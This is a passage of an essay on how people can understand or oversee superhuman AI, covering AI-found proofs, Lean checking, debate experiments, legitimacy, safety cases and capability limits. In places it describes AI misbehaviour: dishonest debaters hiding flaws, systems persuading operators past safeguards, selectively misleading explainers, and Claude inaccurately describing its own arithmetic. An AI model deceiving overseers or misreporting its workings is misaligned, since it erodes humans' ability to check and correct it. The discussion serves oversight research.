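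Anthropic's model found the core algorithm in the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) without human input. On Hexagon, a repository for mathematical papers that does no peer review, the paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". People soon understood more. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, linked to proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had both aimed for simplicity rather than the fastest possible algorithm. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported an even simpler refutation.

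The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced an AI proof of it on 6 November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Two days later, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof and was "no longer an expert on my own conjecture". He believed it because a computer had checked it and human experts had gone over it and understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition. His deference was warranted because he could say whom he was relying on and why.

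In these cases AI found what people hadn't, and people could still follow it afterwards. That isn't very surprising, since following a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But experts start with the proofs that look most rewarding, so their early successes may not be typical. If each result took three weeks to follow, the 372 that OpenAI released in a day would take one person more than 20 years, even if she knew every field. AI companies could produce results faster than people can absorb them, even if every result is comprehensible.

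Mathematicians disagree about what to do. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) denied that OpenAI's release advances the subject and urged colleagues to stop working with the company. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but sees no reason to preserve unsolved problems for that purpose. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, an advisory group that surveyed the profession, recommends that a company releasing papers "not yet understood by anybody" should have them written up readably and, as far as possible, checked by computer, and should help pay for the work of understanding them. Other industries could copy this arrangement, so that whoever profits from an answer nobody understands helps pay for explaining it.

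### What a proof checker leaves out

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check whether each step of a mathematical argument follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Independent mathematicians ran his file through several programs that do this check, and two organisations that support Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof.

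Anyone who trusts the checkers now knows *that* the Riemann hypothesis is true but doesn't understand *why*, and nobody understood why when those organisations confirmed it. Moshkovitz, by contrast, can explain the Unique Games proof in her own words and point out parts of it that might be useful for other problems. Both abilities are on Hills's list, and a person who has only the checkers' verdict has neither.

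In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. That is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want from proofs, but it gives nobody a reason to doubt the theorem, and an engineer who needs only the result can use it right away.

Even knowing that a theorem is true takes some human understanding, because someone has to check that the theorem in the computer is the one people meant. Park describes an attempt to formalize an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős in the proof checker Lean. The automated system lacked some of the necessary mathematics and filled the gap with placeholders, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. Another team completed a version only by assuming the two deepest results without proof. Lean works as designed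 in such cases, so a person has to notice what it actually checked.

This division of labour suits mathematics because the claim is usually short, even when the proof is long. Few decisions in other fields, including lending, rest on a claim that anyone could state so precisely. Park proposes that AI systems be required to express the claims that matter most to a serious decision in a form that a machine can check. This would help with parts of many decisions. For example, a system could prove that a dose follows from a patient's recorded weight. But a checker would not detect that a nurse had entered pounds as kilograms, and Park accepts that a valid proof can rest on false premises or answer the wrong question.

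### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess programs have been superhuman for decades, so researchers can test whether strong players can learn from one. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without data from human games.

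Researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the sequences of moves it chose from worse ones. They kept those that were more typical of its games than of human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on some of these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles, by roughly 6, 16, 25 and 42 percentage points.

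So at least some of the ideas a superhuman program uses were opaque but not beyond human understanding. The players got no explanation in words and had to work out each idea from examples. On Hills's account this is an unusual kind of understanding, because the players could apply an idea to new cases before anyone could say what it was.

The experiment was very small. Each player had about a dozen puzzles per test, so a gain of 6 points comes to a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from practice or from easier puzzles. The scores also measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, not what the players had understood. The researchers had dropped every pattern that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the experiment didn't test whether people could learn those patterns. The players were among the best in the world,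 but a rule that relied on such teaching would have to work for ordinary officials.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A person who can't learn what a system knows may still be able to judge between two systems that disagree. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to do this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers, each tries to expose the other's errors, and a human who knows less than either picks the winner.

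The argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which studies how much work problems take. Suppose the judge has time to check only a short argument. If an expert claims that some guest list drawn from 100 people satisfies all the conditions in a 3-SAT puzzle, he can show her the list and she can check it. If he claims that no list does, he has nothing so short to show her, but in a debate his opponent can try to produce a list that works. If the opponent is as capable as the expert and fails, the judge has reason to believe the claim without checking all 2¹⁰⁰ lists herself.

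Longer debates extend this. Suppose an expert claims that White can win a board game within ten moves, counting both players' moves, and each player always has 30 to choose from. The game can go about 590 trillion ways, but the judge needs to see only one of them, because if the claim is false, the opponent can pick the reply that refutes it. In terms of complexity theory, a judge with limited time can check answers to problems in the class NP when one expert helps her, and to problems in PSPACE, which is thought to be much larger, when two perfect debaters oppose each other.

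A real debater, even an honest one, might need an impossible amount of computation to find the flaw in a long argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras changed the rules so that for many problems, the honest side needs only a manageable amount of work, even if the dishonest side can do far more. A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps. Both sides may then know that some step is wrong but be unable to find it.

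Experiments have mostly favoured debate over advice from a single expert. Irving and colleagues began with a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about stories that the human judges couldn't read. Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024).

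| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Image classifier | 59%, with random pixels | 89% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74%, with one adviser who might be lying | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 48%, with no help | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60%, with no help | 88% |

The judges' main handicap in these experiments was that they couldn't see the story or the whole image. A judge who faces a superhuman system might see everything and still not follow it. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a situation closer to this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate again beat a single adviser, but when the weaker models acting as judges could see everything, it didn't reliably beat letting them answer the question themselves.

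The gap in ability also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points stronger. In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent scores about one point in eleven. The overseer's estimated success rate was 52% in debates, but only about 10% when it had to notice a back door in computer code.

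A correct verdict doesn't amount to understanding either. Suppose a judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment correctly decides why a character left home because one debater quoted a decisive sentence. She then knows the answer and perhaps one reason for it, but she would need another debate to say what the character would have done had his brother stayed. A judge of the board game has seen one line of play out of 590 trillion. Judges could gain understanding if the debaters happened to show them what the outcome depended on, but the rules reward debaters for winning the judge's vote.

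That is enough for some purposes. A safety official deciding whether to stop a release may need only the right answer, but she couldn't then explain the decision to the people it affects, except by telling them who won the debate.

### Authority over people who can't follow the reasons

Suppose a government adopts a superhuman system's plan to raise the pension age to 70, and no minister can follow the system's reasoning. Even if the plan is excellent, many political philosophers would doubt that the government may impose it.

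John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. The justification for that power must use "public reason", meaning reasons that citizens can follow. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories like this assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Philip Pettit's theory makes the same assumption. For Pettit, people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, including power that is never used. To control that power, citizens must be able to tell when an interference is arbitrary. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects a similar problem for theories that base the legitimacy of law on its human origins, once AI systems write and apply it.

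The instrumental reply is that good results suffice. Joseph Raz's *service conception* is the best-known version. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by using their own judgement. A lorry driver has good reason not to cross a bridge that will collapse under him. He does better by obeying the posted weight limit than by inspecting the bridge, and he needn't know any engineering. On this view, the pensioners needn't understand the system's reasoning either, so long as the system serves them well.

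David Estlund objects that knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to rule, and he calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor who knows what you should eat can't order you to eat it. Raz partly avoids this objection by exempting matters in which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious example, and a nation's choice of how to divide money between workers and pensioners may be another.

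Rost separately argues that Raz's account works only where people can assess the authority's record. Drivers can see whether bridges collapse, but citizens will have to wait perhaps thirty years to learn how a pension reform turned out, and they will never see how the alternatives would have done. Today, people usually rely on experts to make such assessments. Few voters can follow a central bank's models, but economists outside the bank can, and they criticise it in public. If no human can follow an AI system's reasoning, those critics become much less useful, and so do the courts and parliaments that rely on them. Rost finds that checks which normally work independently start to fail together, because they all depend on the same human ability to oversee.

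The instrumental reply is therefore strongest where results are quick, visible and uncontroversial, and it is weak for a pension reform. The government could do better by using the system to draft options and then choosing one for reasons that ministers can state and defend. Citizens could dispute those reasons even if they couldn't follow how the system found the options.

### Dropping the demand

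Lawmakers who expect superhuman systems could stop requiring anyone to understand the systems' decisions and require good results instead. A reliabilist would accept this if the tests of those results were sound. A record of success can justify a person in relying on a system, but it does not by itself give her an understanding of a decision under any of the accounts of understanding.

Judging a system by its track record works better the sooner the results come in. A weather service can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather within a month. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of a system's pension reforms fail, a government would need to see 29 successes in a row, and each could take decades to judge. And unless people can recognise a bad result, a superhuman system's record may only reflect how good it is at producing results that look right to them.

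### Moving the demand to limits and safety cases

A person can understand what a system is able to affect without understanding why it makes each decision. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program doesn't know why it moved its knight, but knows that it can't move twice in a row or take money from her bank account. A law could likewise require overseers to understand a system's permissions, the safeguards around it and the argument that these are adequate, rather than the reasons for each decision.

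Security engineers often rely on what Elgin calls a felicitous falsehood, the assumption that a system will do the worst thing its permissions allow. This is false of most systems most of the time, but it lets engineers ignore how the system reasons and concentrate on the damage it could do. An examiner can also test the abilities involved by asking an overseer what would happen if one safeguard failed. The overseer can leave some details to specialists and record that she has done so.

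The assumption is only as reliable as the engineers' list of what the system could do. A system that can only send written answers to one operator can't open a door, but it might persuade the operator to open one. A system that is better than people at finding such indirect routes may find some that aren't on the list. Engineers can shorten the list by restricting the system further, for example to yes-or-no answers, but this makes it much less useful.

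Requiring people to understand proofs of a system's limits, rather than its reasoning, also fails those who want reasons for a decision. If a superhuman system refuses someone a loan, a proof that it can't lend more than 10,000 euros doesn't explain the refusal. Such proofs are better suited to weapons and frontier models, where people mainly fear what the system could do, than to decisions about individuals.

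### Letting AI explain

People could instead ask an AI system to explain what they can't follow, but they would then face the regress Durán and Jongsma describe, in which each explanation tool needs another to check it. A superhuman explainer would make this problem worse because it could also be superhumanly persuasive.

The regress stops wherever a person can check something for herself. Moshkovitz used an AI model to work through the Unique Games paper, but she did not need to trust it much, because Lean verified the theorem and she knew the field well enough to judge the ideas. People today can check much less of an AI explanation of why a pension reform will work thirty years from now.

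On an ability-based account of understanding, someone who can correctly predict altered cases without the AI's help understands, no matter who taught her. If understanding is knowledge of the true cause, passing such a test isn't quite enough, because the AI could have taught her a convenient story that fits the test cases. For example, Claude said it added by carrying the one, a method that would have given the right sum every time but wasn't the one Claude used.

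Someone has to decide what a simplified explanation leaves out. An AI system that knows far more than its listener could lead her to any conclusion by choosing which true facts to include, as the lender did with the part-time workers. Using explainers from different companies is only a limited safeguard, because models trained on much the same text may share the same errors. An overseer who can't check an explanation should therefore record that she deferred to the system rather than that she understood the matter herself.

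### A limit on what companies may build

The remaining option is to keep the demand and forbid systems that fail it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a related proposal on 30 November 2026, under which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

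Their suggested yardstick, which comes from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* words or pieces of words that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *pᵢ*)

If a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on that text is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

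Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more capable in other ways.

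Perplexity is also a strange way to compare models with people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models of the time predicted text better than humans did. If the limit were human performance on this measure, companies would have passed it years ago with models that weren't superhuman in most other respects. Companies would instead have to set limits by comparing models with one another, then work out separately what each level of perplexity means for human control.

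Limiting what AI systems can do wouldn't ensure that people understand them either. The bank's neural network has no superhuman abilities worth worrying about, yet nobody can follow its weights. A drug-discovery system might be far better than any chemist and still produce drugs that doctors can test in ordinary trials. If lawmakers want understanding, they need to require it more directly, for example by forbidding a company to put a system in charge unless independent overseers have passed tests of how well they understand it.

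How strict such a limit would be depends on what it counts as understanding. If people had to be able to explain all of a model's behaviour from its internal workings, the limit would already ban every large language model. If they needed a simplified model that predicts the system's serious failures, the limit would allow many narrow systems and probably exclude a general-purpose agent that runs a company unsupervised. If overseers could defer to experts on everything, the limit would exclude almost nothing, because a company can usually find an expert willing to sign off. A drafter would have to state which parts of the safety case overseers must be able to defend without deferring to experts.

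The main argument against any such limit is that it would deprive people of benefits. If a superhuman system found a cure that no one could explain, people would die if that cure were banned. This is a good reason to apply the limit only to particular uses. A regulator can allow a drug that nobody understands if trials can show that it works and doctors can stop giving it. She has much less reason to allow a system that nobody understands to run a power grid or train its own successor, because one failure could do irreversible damage and she can't run a trial first.
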